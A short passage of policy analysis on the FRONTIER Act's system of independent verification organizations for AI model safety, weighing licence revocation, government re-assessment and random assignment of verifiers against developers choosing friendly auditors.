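The FRONTIER Act has some defences against this. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The government could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. This would work like Gujarat's back-checks if a different organization did the extra assessment.

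But the developer would still pick the IVO. The bill already lets the government charge large developers a fee to fund a register of them. Congress could extend that fee to pay for verification and have the government assign IVOs to developers. Some people would reasonably distrust an administration to make that choice, given the political pressure on its own testing center. Drawing the IVO at random from the qualified ones would give both officials and developers less room to choose a friendly one.
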